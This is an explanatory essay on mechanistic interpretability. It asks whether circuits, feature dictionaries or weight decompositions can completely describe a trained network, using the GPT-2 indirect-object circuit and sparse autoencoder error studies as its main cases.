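# Circuits, features or weights: which description of a trained neural network is complete?

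## What a complete description would be, and the three candidates

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the arithmetic, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers (the weights, or parameters) until the program does well on a large collection of examples. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights. Anyone who has a model's files can run it and read every number in it. Explaining how those numbers produce a particular answer is much harder, and the research field that attempts it is called mechanistic interpretability.

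Researchers describe a trained network at three levels. Some look for circuits, the subsets of connected parts that produce a given behaviour. Others look for features, meaningful patterns in the network's internal activity. A third group tries to split the weights into parts with recognisable functions. Each level has had advocates who hoped it would provide a complete description, but their disagreement is hard to judge without a clear definition of "complete".

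### The parts of a transformer

Most of the arithmetic inside a network is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and a neuron is a single position in one of these vectors. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations are recomputed for each input.

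Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe the path of these vectors through the layers as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every block reads from and adds to. There are two kinds of block. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that a head working at the word "it" can fetch something from a noun ten words back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies the nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Because every block adds its output to the stream, the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

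h_L = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L

Here h_0 is the starting vector. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, mostly multiplies by a constant. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

The sum lets researchers calculate how much each block added to the final vector. This captures only part of a block's effect, because its output also changes the input to every later block.

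### Circuits, features and weights

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph. The full graph has a node for every block and an arrow for every flow of information, and a circuit is the part that does a particular job. Researchers search for circuits in two ways. Some collect many prompts that exercise one capability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of heads and MLPs that still performs it. Others take a single prompt and trace how internal features influence one another on the way to the next token. Either way, researchers deliberately leave the rest of the network out of the circuit because they assume it is irrelevant to the job.

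A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for one property of the input or one intermediate result, such as "this text is in French". Researchers initially hoped to find one such property per neuron. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers began looking for features as directions in activation space. They measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction.

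The usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest case, where two features share a single number. Suppose the first feature raises the number and the second lowers it. If each is rarely present, the two almost never occur together, so one ReLU can recover the first feature from the positive values and another, with the sign flipped, can recover the second from the negative values. The error approaches zero as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. When both features are present, they partly cancel, and this crosstalk between overlapping directions is called interference.

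Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons. They also caution that a known representation may be incomplete. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not establish that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. Other structures, not yet found, may also affect whether the model refuses.

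The third candidate starts from the weights. A single weight out of billions has no meaning a person could read, so the unit here is a weight component, one of several parts that add up to the original matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, motivate this approach by noting that the parameters, together with the nonlinear functions, carry out the computations that produce the activations. They also observe that a network does not appear to use all its weights at once. If part of a matrix responds only to directions at right angles to the current activation, that part outputs zero and has no effect for that input. If different inputs leave different parts idle, a few parts might be enough to describe what the network does on any one input.

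These levels can be combined, because a circuit is a graph whose nodes can be attention heads, neurons, features or weight components. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, draw circuits of weight components. The question "circuits or features?" is therefore often about which nodes to use in the circuit.

### Comparing a description with the network

To check a description, researchers put it in the network's place, or keep only the parts of the network it names, and compare the outputs with the original network's. For language models, they mostly use cross-entropy loss and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and lower is better. KL divergence compares the original's predictions with the substitute's. If the original gives token i the probability p_i and the substitute gives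 it q_i, the divergence is Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

A description can match how well a model predicts the correct token and still get wrong what the model does. Suppose the original gives the correct token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, while a substitute gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.69 on this token, so the substitute is flawless by that measure, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

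The other basic tool is ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and seeing what changes. The removed activation has to be replaced with something. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over many inputs, and resampling uses its value on some other input. The choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion. For example, a head that outputs nearly the same vector on every input may look vital under zero ablation, because later layers depend on that constant, but useless under mean ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues ablate weights instead, and they count it as an advantage that their method needs no such baseline for activations.

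### Complete in a trivial sense

A trained network's architecture and weights together fix its output on every possible input, so a copy of them is a complete description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, writing that in this sense "we can have a complete description of the network and its computations". Yet nobody they know feels able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog or selects one move over another in the board game Go. The training code, by contrast, fits on a few screens, and practitioners understand it well enough to teach it and invent variants.

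According to Lillicrap and Kording, the weights lack compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, where however many rules a player writes down, adding the missing ones would generally improve play considerably. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad abilities are more like Go, because most of what these networks contain comes from the world, which is full of facts that can't be derived from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns, and are red in a famous song. They also report that networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that nobody can understand the compressed versions either. They recommend studying how networks learn instead.

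Some researchers still hold this position. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that nothing about a network is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight and every activation. They attribute the difficulty to complexity instead. They want a theory that covers training and coarse statistics, and they don't aim to describe everything because a map at the world's full resolution would be as large as the world. Neuroscientists had met the same puzzle earlier. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network whose connections, dynamics, learning rule and entire training history are already known.

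The argument from incompressibility seems strong against any short summary of everything a network has learned. It is weaker against a description that is long in total but short wherever someone consults it, like an encyclopaedia, where a reader can use one entry without reading the other volumes. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an intermediate language for describing trained networks may exist. Their test for a useful one is much harder than agreement with an existing network: a person should be able to write a powerful network in it directly, with no training.

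Bushnaq and colleagues remark that without some requirement of simplicity, one could call the whole model a single component and declare the decomposition complete. That claim would be true but useless, for the same reason that a copy of the weights is.

### Four demands

The real dispute, then, is over which short, usable description loses nothing that matters. Four demands make this definite enough to test:

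1. The description reproduces the network's output.
2. It stays right when someone removes or changes parts of the network.
3. It covers all inputs and behaviours, including those the researcher did not pick.
4. It is short enough for a person to use.

Most evaluation begins with demand 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient, because quite different machinery can give the same answers. Demand 2 is meant to catch such cases. Suppose two parts add +5 and −5 to the same number. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a description that omits the pair passes demand 1. Removing only one changes the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count both parts as important, while a researcher who only removed them together would count neither.

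Many results that look strong on the first two demands explain very little of a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to trace. They also warn that researchers may find one real pathway, such as an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris, and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Better coverage lengthens the description, so meeting demand 3 makes demand 4 harder to meet. Researchers can measure an explanation's length in bits, though this is only a rough guide to what a person can follow.

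A copy of the weights fully meets the first three. It gives the right output for every input, and if someone alters the network, making the same alteration to the copy restores the match. But it fails the fourth, and accuracy can't make up for that. The description "It predicts the next word" meets the fourth but fails the first three.

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar tension, mostly with biology in mind. Carl Craver and David Kaplan measure completeness against the mechanism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, a complete model in their sense would describe all the parts, properties, activities and organisation relevant to a phenomenon, and nothing irrelevant. They call this "Salmon completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Critics took them to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better, which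 would make every useful abstraction seem defective. Craver denies holding that view, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, and grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. On this reading, completeness is an ideal to approach, and a model can explain a good deal while falling well short of it.

Whether a description of a neural network is complete depends almost entirely on which parts of the network are relevant to the phenomenon being explained. If the phenomenon is one grammatical behavior, most of the weights may well be irrelevant, and a small circuit could be complete. If the phenomenon is everything the model does, it is doubtful that much is irrelevant. Two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about completeness because they have different phenomena in mind.

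Philosophy offers less help in judging whether a description is complete. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, objected that existing accounts require an explanation to include all the relevant features but don't specify how to show that it does. He proposed simulating a mathematical model of the mechanism to check whether the known parameters suffice. For a neural network, where the simulation is exact and takes very little compute, this test meets demand 1 but doesn't address the other three.

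### A layer with four weights

A single layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to pull the three levels apart. Let its weight matrix W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first output is then twice the first input plus the second, and the second output is the first input plus twice the second. W is the sum of two components:

- A is 3 times the projection onto (1, 1)/√2. Its rows are (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5).
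- B is 1 times the projection onto (1, −1)/√2. Its rows are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Component A triples what the two inputs have in common, and component B passes on their difference unchanged. The features in this example are the same two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1).

On the input (1, 1) the output is (3, 3). All four connections carry signal, so a circuit made of connections is the whole layer. Only one feature is active. Of the two weight components, A is sufficient, because the input is at right angles to B's input direction, so B contributes (0, 0). Deleting, halving or doubling B would leave the output at (3, 3). The description "A alone" meets demands 1, 2 and 4 for this input.

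On the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 1). A now gives (1.5, 1.5) and B gives (0.5, −0.5), and both are needed to produce the output. Both features are also active. The circuit is smaller than before, because only the two connections from the first input carry a nonzero value.

Suppose a researcher had tested only inputs such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). The claim "A is the whole layer" would have passed every test on those inputs, however careful. On (1, 0), A's output differs from the layer's by (0.5, −0.5). The squared length of that error is a tenth of the output's, small enough to pass for noise. On (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) while the layer outputs (1, −1), so A misses the entire output.

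The layer can also be split another way. Let C keep the first column of W and D the second, with zeros elsewhere. C and D also add up to W, and each is as simple as A or B because it reads one direction and writes one direction. The results are now reversed, since (1, 0) needs only C and (1, 1) needs both. Nothing in the matrix favors either pair, but the data might. A and B give the shorter account if the two inputs are usually equal, and C and D do if usually only one is nonzero. A network can therefore have several correct explanations, and its weights alone may not determine which is shortest.

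## A circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small

Anyone can check a description of a four-weight layer by hand, but checking a description of a language model requires a procedure. Many researchers start from the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, handles one narrow piece of grammar, and they set out three criteria for judging the circuit they found. The circuit did reasonably well on two and failed the hardest test of the third, completeness.

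### The task and the heads

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by taking the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Logits are the raw numbers the model assigns to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John".

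Wang and colleagues claim that the model's heads roughly follow three steps: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They found these heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on the Mary-and-John sentence, but replaced what one head sends to one chosen destination with the value that head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the score dropped a lot, that route mattered. After finding the heads that directly affected the output, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back to the early layers. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

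| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
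| Name Mover | 3 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence is better for some of these roles than for others, and it is good for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name directly through each Name Mover's weights, and that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

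They also took apart the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads. It has two components, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name it is. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both components were reversed or random, and found that a simple sum fitted the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if that component is intact and −1 if it is reversed, while "name" is 1 if intact, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. The average error is 7% of the normal score. When only the position is reversed, the predicted score is −1.32 and the measured score was −0.99, so the model then favours "John". These heads therefore mostly pass along a position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues skipped several checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also say they don't understand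 why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

### How much of the score the circuit recovers

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the other heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", separately for each template. These averages still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

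Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, and F(M) for that of the whole model M. The first criterion, faithfulness, asks for a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues then compared this circuit with a cruder one that had no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token classes. The cruder circuit had 13 heads, half the original number, and its gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, so including the other 13 heads needs a different justification.

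### Redundancy and the other two criteria

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can perform the task alone. Someone proposes {A} as the circuit. The circuit and the model both score 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. If we then remove A from both, the circuit is empty and scores 0, but the model still has B and scores 1. The faithfulness test could not detect that the proposed circuit left out half of the mechanism.

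Wang and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2. They knocked out all three Name Movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had made little direct difference before, were now writing the correct name. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers, using a 2% cut-off on effect size that they admit was arbitrary, so the circuit's boundary is somewhat imprecise. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published it, even gives the total as 28 heads instead of 26.

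Before the knockout, only four of the backups behaved much like Name Movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two followed "John". One of the Negative Name Movers also switched from hurting to helping after the knockout. Wang and colleagues guess that this behavior, which nobody designed, comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them, but they did not test the idea.

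Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch redundancy. For every subset K of the circuit, it asks for a small value of

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example with two heads, K = {A} gives |0 − 1| = 1, the worst possible result. If K is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness.

A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore tried only a few, chosen in three ways:

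- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed each class of heads as a whole.
- They built up K greedily, adding one head at a time from ten random candidates, to make the mismatch between circuit and model as large as they could.

The first two methods found only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal score. One of its sets consists of two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because the sets mix heads from different classes, Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

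One bad subset is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, but testing any feasible number of subsets can't show that it is complete. Wang and colleagues would have had good reason to report success if they had stopped after the first two methods. The circuit of 13 heads failed those easier tests, so the extra heads in the larger circuit make the description hold up better when an obvious group is removed. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

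The third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some subset K of the other heads that gives a large value of

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The subset is needed because heads can be redundant. In the circuit {A, B}, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B lowers the score from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. In GPT-2, removing the strongest S-Inhibition Head after three others lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.24. For the weakest backup heads, the score falls only from 0.45 to 0.41. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56, which is a low threshold.

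### Circuits that become complete by losing parts

The formulas don't always match the words they are supposed to define. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows this with a model of three nodes. Node A performs the task perfectly, a second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the model adds up their outputs. Removing a node means setting its output to zero.

The circuit made of A and the +1 node counts as incomplete because its sum is off by one, so it scores 0 while the model scores 1. Adding the −1 node fixes this, but so does deleting the +1 node, since A alone passes the completeness test. All three nodes together count as minimal because deleting either constant alone ruins the output, even though deleting both at once has no effect. This result depends on how finely a researcher draws the graph, since the same network stops being minimal if the two constants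 are drawn as one node.

The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace each constant with itself, so nothing would change. But switching to mean ablation does not solve the problem in general, because the same problem arises when the two nodes output +z and −z, where z varies across inputs.

Niels and Iván also point out that the completeness formula requires a circuit to include every backup head, and that this requirement is debatable. Backup heads matter only after other heads are removed, so someone who wants to know how GPT-2 completes an ordinary sentence could reasonably leave them out. Wang and colleagues' formula suits someone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing heads, and who therefore needs to know about the backups.

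### Tests with a reference point

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) supplied comparisons in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, using tests that require no search over subsets. They examined six circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. The other four, including the indirect-object circuit, came from trained models. The two compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, and the indirect-object circuit failed all three.

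The circuit passes the first strict test if it outscores the model on 40% to 60% of random sentences. It did so on 24%, well short of that range, though the other three circuits from trained models managed only 3% to 10%. To pass the second test, the score of what remains after the circuit is removed must be statistically independent of the intact model's score. The two scores were not independent (p = 0.01), so some information about the task survives outside the circuit. For the third test, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were useless, and measured the effect of cutting one of the added connections. Cutting some of the circuit's own connections had no more effect than this. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss.

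Shi and colleagues also found evidence that the circuit isn't accidental. They compared it with random circuits of various sizes, and it was significantly more faithful than those containing 90% of the model's connections. Even a random circuit that large can lack a connection the task depends on.

Oddly, when they ablated with activations from a sentence with different names, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

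### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, questioned the 87% figure. They list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace the removed values with, and which positions in the text to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

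Then they varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit while leaving the circuit alone:

- Ablating connections instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. With ablation at the positions the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.
- Substituting values from another sentence gave lower scores than substituting averages.
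- Ablating at every position in the text also lowered the score.
- Using more sentences to compute the averages raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The result above 100% is the most awkward, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues argue that a test on connections is the one that matches the description.

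The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so if we average first, the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated the percentages first.

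The results also varied widely around these averages. On some sentences the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. These outliers may not mean much, since such percentages arise easily when the model's own difference is close to zero. But even the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Because overshoots and shortfalls can cancel out, a circuit can have an excellent average without matching the model on many sentences.

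Miller and colleagues think that often there is no correct ablation until the researcher has said what the circuit is supposed to explain. They show why with a compiled transformer that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but substituting values from another input preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the known circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same ablation.

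Mean ablation keeps the information that a name comes next, so the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John but not how it decides to use a name in the first place. A researcher who wants to include that decision would use zero ablation and would probably find a bigger circuit.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The greedy search showed that Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing something, but it gave no method for finding the missing parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer one. They sort the places where several connections meet into three kinds, named after logic gates, and illustrate them with a toy transformer in which two heads feed one output:

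| Gate | Both heads on | Only first | Only second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most search methods use noising. They start from the intact run on the original sentence, replace one activation at a time with a corrupted value, and keep whatever changes the output when replaced. In the table, this means starting with both heads on and switching one off. The AND and ADDER outputs fall, the former from 1 to 0, so the search finds these heads. The OR output stays at 1, so neither head looks important. If the search makes each deletion permanent, it removes the first OR head it tests, then keeps the second because removing that one as well would change the output. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of the search.

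Denoising instead starts from a run on the corrupted sentence ("neither" in the table) and restores one original activation at a time. Restoring either head raises the OR output from 0 to 1, so the test detects both heads. The AND output stays at 0 until both heads are restored, so this time the test misses the AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task and checked the labels by cutting one or two connections into the same node. At AND gates, cutting two did about as much damage as cutting one. At OR gates, cutting one did very little damage. At ADDER gates, cutting a second connection did substantially more damage.

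They then checked which of Wang and colleagues' classes each head belonged to. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, as expected if those heads are interchangeable. For example, several Induction Heads fed one S-Inhibition Head. AND gates mostly combined inputs from different classes. An Induction Head, for instance, needed input from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. This is decent independent support for the classes, since the gate labels came from the searches and not from anyone's interpretation of what the heads do.

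Adding denoising also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections, EdgePruning, one of the three search methods they tested, produced about 90 more disagreements per pair with noising alone than with noising and denoising together. Researchers who use noising alone can therefore easily publish different circuits for the same behaviour.

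These results call for caution. Chen and colleagues avoid Wang and colleagues' completeness formula because they consider sampling a few subsets unreliable. Instead, they measure how badly the model does without the circuit, which is close to the measure that Shi and colleagues found insufficient on the same task. The labels also depend on giving both searches the same number of connections, because otherwise many ADDER connections are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues concede that their circuits are no more faithful than existing ones and that their contribution is mostly theoretical.

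An OR gate is also a doubtful model of a backup head. In the table, both heads are active in the intact run. A backup head that stays inactive until the main head is removed has no useful activation in the intact run, so restoring that activation would do nothing, and denoising too could miss the head.

### The circuit against the four demands

The circuit meets the demand for brevity better than the others. A person can learn its 26 heads in seven classes, and the three-step procedure they carry out, in an afternoon and use that knowledge. The circuit is brief partly because it leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues never ablated them while testing the circuit, so all 12 ran in full each time. Knocking out any single MLP after the first does little harm, but knocking out all 11 of these at once lowers the score from 3.56 to −1.1. The task therefore depends on MLPs whose role is missing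 from the circuit's description.

The circuit only partially reproduces the model's output. The 87% is an average, depends on the ablation used, and covers only the logit difference between two names. GPT-2 gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens, and the logit difference doesn't measure most of that. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) put the model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%, far below the 99.3% when only the two names are compared, presumably because the correct name also had to beat every other token.

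The circuit stays accurate when researchers remove a whole class of attention heads, but not when they remove the combinations of heads that the greedy search found.

Wang and colleagues did not aim to cover all inputs, and a small change to the sentences produced behavior outside their analysis. They reasoned that the model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the circuit had led them to a real weakness. But on the new sentences the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which is absent from the original templates, and Wang and colleagues say that their analysis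 does not cover this behavior.

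## Feature dictionaries and the activity they leave unexplained

Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how GPT-2 handles one kind of sentence, whereas researchers who work with features want a description that applies to any text. They train a dictionary, a long list of directions in activation space, and write each activation as a combination of a few entries. The most ambitious hope for this method is that a large enough dictionary would list everything the network represents at the point where the activations are taken. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trace this conjecture to earlier work on dictionaries. They call a list canonical if it is unique, includes every feature, and has no entry that breaks down into simpler ones.

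### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from that list. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version:

1. The encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc). The list f has one number for each latent, meaning each entry in the dictionary.
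2. Most of the numbers in f are zero, so f is a sparse code. Researchers call the average number of active latents per token L0.
3. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each latent owns one column of W_dec, which is its direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus the active directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

Training adjusts the weights and the constants b to minimise

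‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, the sum penalizes activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise training could double the directions' lengths and halve the activations, which would lower the sum without making the code any sparser.

The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose a single latent should have activation 1 and λ is 1. The loss at activation a is (1 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 0.5, so the trained dictionary gives the latent half its true strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage. They largely removed it by computing which latents are on separately from how strong they are, and applying the penalty only to the first computation. Other designs keep only the k largest activations (TopK) or set activations below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU).

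### Reconstruction, behaviour and units

A complete dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activations, and the model has to behave as before when the reconstructions replace them. The latents also have to be the units the model itself uses. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, because many sets of directions can add up to the same vector.

For reconstruction, researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains. For behaviour, many use the loss recovered:

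1 − (loss with the dictionary − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The percentage of loss recovered can make a dictionary look better than it is, because the baseline replaces a whole layer's activations with zeros, which usually does severe damage to the model's predictions. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0, and the loss with the dictionary is 3.4. The dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, but the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the correct next token has fallen by about a third from its normal value.

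Variance is also a poor guide to what affects behaviour. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues describe a case where the direction with the most variance had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for it, compared with two in a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output.

The survey also gives an example of the opposite. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took the vectors a model uses for particular concepts and separated out the component most closely tied to the words the model was likely to produce. This component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with another concept's component, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the vector instead, this happened in only 5%. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. If the result holds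 up, a dictionary that explains 80% of the variance might be missing almost nothing important, or a great deal.

### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error x − x̂, the part of an activation x that a dictionary's reconstruction x̂ leaves out. They used existing dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted a single matrix on 150,000 of these activations to predict the error from x, and tested it on the rest.

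The dictionary computes x̂ from x, so some function of x must predict the error perfectly. Surprisingly, a purely linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary and averaged over the coordinates of the vector. A separate linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage could explain this, because an error that always points along x is easy to predict. Engels and colleagues ruled it out as the main cause because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, whereas shrinkage alone would put it near 1.

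They then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same L0. Larger dictionaries had less total error and less linearly predictable error. The remaining error, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size, and fell somewhat in other layers.

For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 60 active latents per token, they fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance. Shi and colleagues give it as

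0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^−0.317

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves 22%, and one with a billion would leave 19%. The 19% figure and the floor of 18.6% are both extrapolations, since a billion latents is far more than any dictionary in the fit had. But the larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones, so there is little sign that size alone will solve the problem.

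### What the remaining error might be

Engels and colleagues argue that features the dictionary has not yet learned, which a bigger dictionary would eventually find, explain the linear part of the error better than the nonlinear part. One of their tests was whether a linear function could predict a vector's squared length. It can when the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength, because every active feature then adds a fixed amount to the squared length. The prediction worked well for the activations themselves and for the linear error, but notably less well for the nonlinear error.

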